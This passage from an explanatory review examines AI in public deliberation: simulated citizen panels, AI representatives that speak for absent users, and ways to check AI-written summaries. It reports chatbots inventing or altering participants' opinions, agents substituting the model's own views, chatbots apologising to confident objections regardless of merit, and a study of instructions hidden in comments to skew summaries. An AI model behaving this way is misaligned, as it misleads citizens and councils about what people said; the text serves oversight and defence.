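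The models in this study had their reasoning switched off, which may have hurt their performance. The models in the Brazilian experiment had been trained on real choices among the same policies, and the contrast suggests that data on the question at hand matters more than a better model or a richer character sketch. However, having some real data is not enough. Jang and colleagues built agents from the records of 498 real respondents to a 2017 survey on two nuclear reactors, from which the organisers had drawn the panel for a deliberative poll. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed.

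Simulated discussion can produce false agreement too. The researchers had six simulated citizens, three on each side, debate for three rounds. On six of the seven questions they could test this way, the even split became a clear majority. Participants gave reasons for both sides and replied to each other more as the debates went on. But when the researchers repeated the debates without letting participants see what the others had written, five of the six models produced nearly the same results. In those models, the discussion had little to do with the outcome, so it would be misleading to report that the simulated panel "came to agree."

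Jang and colleagues think such debates are better used to find arguments. The panel could run one before it meets, keep any objections its members had not thought of, and ignore the vote.

### Representatives for people who are absent

Some systems now build an agent for a particular person rather than a type of person. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI representative interviews its user, keeps notes on their views, and joins discussions while the user is away. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. Users can edit or withdraw whatever their agent writes, which people simulated in a survey cannot do.

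Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that when an agent lacks information about the user, it falls back on the model's own view of the topic. Similarity is only indirect evidence of this, because people who share an interest may actually agree. The comparison also includes only 33 opinions written after topic interviews.

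The voting procedure adds more guesswork. Each agent ranks the proposed group statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner. When someone adds a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until each agent updates its own. Until then, the "consensus" can depend on rankings that neither the users nor their agents made.

The site emails users once a week about the one thing their agent has done that a language model judges most likely to misrepresent them. This is a sensible use of users' limited attention. But an opinion remains even if the user ignores the email, so a group cannot treat silence as approval.

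### Who would notice a fabrication

The panel has a good chance of catching a false statement about a named member if that member reads the summary, because members know what they said themselves. If the summary credits a view to "several residents", each member can assume that it came from somebody else. Members who met in person may remember that nobody expressed that view, but people who send their opinions separately to a mediator can't check this way because they didn't hear what the others said. In a consultation with 30,000 replies, no contributor can tell whether a claim about "most respondents" is true.

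Even a member checking their own entry can miss errors. They may skim the entry, forget exactly what they wrote or, like many participants in the Habermas Machine experiments, prefer the AI's wording to their own. A member who spots an error should ask for the record to be checked, not just tell the chatbot that it is wrong. Chatbots sometimes accept a confident objection whether or not it is justified, so a chatbot's apology is weak evidence that it made a mistake.

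### Links, approval and audits

Linking each sentence of a summary to the comments behind it helps most with invented opinions, because a reader can follow the link and see that no comment supports the sentence. Quotations are the easiest to check, since ordinary software can search the comments for the exact words and reject any quotation that does not appear. A person has to judge paraphrases, and the poor record of Google's AI summaries shows that a link can lead to a real source that does not support the sentence. Links are also weak evidence of agreement. Three linked comments show that three people said something, but checking a claim about "most members" requires a list of all members, including those who gave no view.

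Asking participants to approve their own entries catches opinions that the chatbot has altered. This works best before the group summary is written, so that the summariser starts from text people have confirmed. It does not address invented facts, and members still cannot confirm one another's entries. The form should include the answer "I didn't say anything about this", because quiet members may otherwise approve, out of politeness, opinions that the chatbot invented for them.

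For large consultations, staff can check a random sample of claims against the comments. If a share p of the claims is fabricated, a sample of n will include at least one fabrication with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 2 per cent are fabricated, a sample of 50 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one. If staff check 100 claims and find no fabrications, they can be about 95 per cent sure that the fabrication rate is below 3 per cent. But a sample can easily miss the one claim that determines the decision. A council would do better to check every claim about what "most" people think, since a summary has relatively few of them, and to sample the rest.

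The checkers should not rely entirely on another model. De la Fuente and colleagues used a model to flag possible errors in chatbots' answers to ordinary voting questions, but seven analysts then coded the answers by hand and rechecked 300 of them. Goldberg and colleagues add that a body independent of the organisers could review AI-written summaries before publication and hear appeals. They also say the public should be able to read all the comments, including those that moderators removed.

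Access to the comments can also help readers detect deliberate tampering. Gudiño-Rosero studied attacks in which a participant hides instructions to the model inside a comment to make the resulting statement exaggerate one view or suppress another. Reasoning models were less susceptible to these attacks. A reader could not notice such an attack from the finished statement alone, but might find the instruction in the comments.

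A panel of ten can use a simpler remedy for invented agreement. Before the summary goes to the council, the chair can read out each sentence that begins "the panel agreed" and ask for a show of hands.
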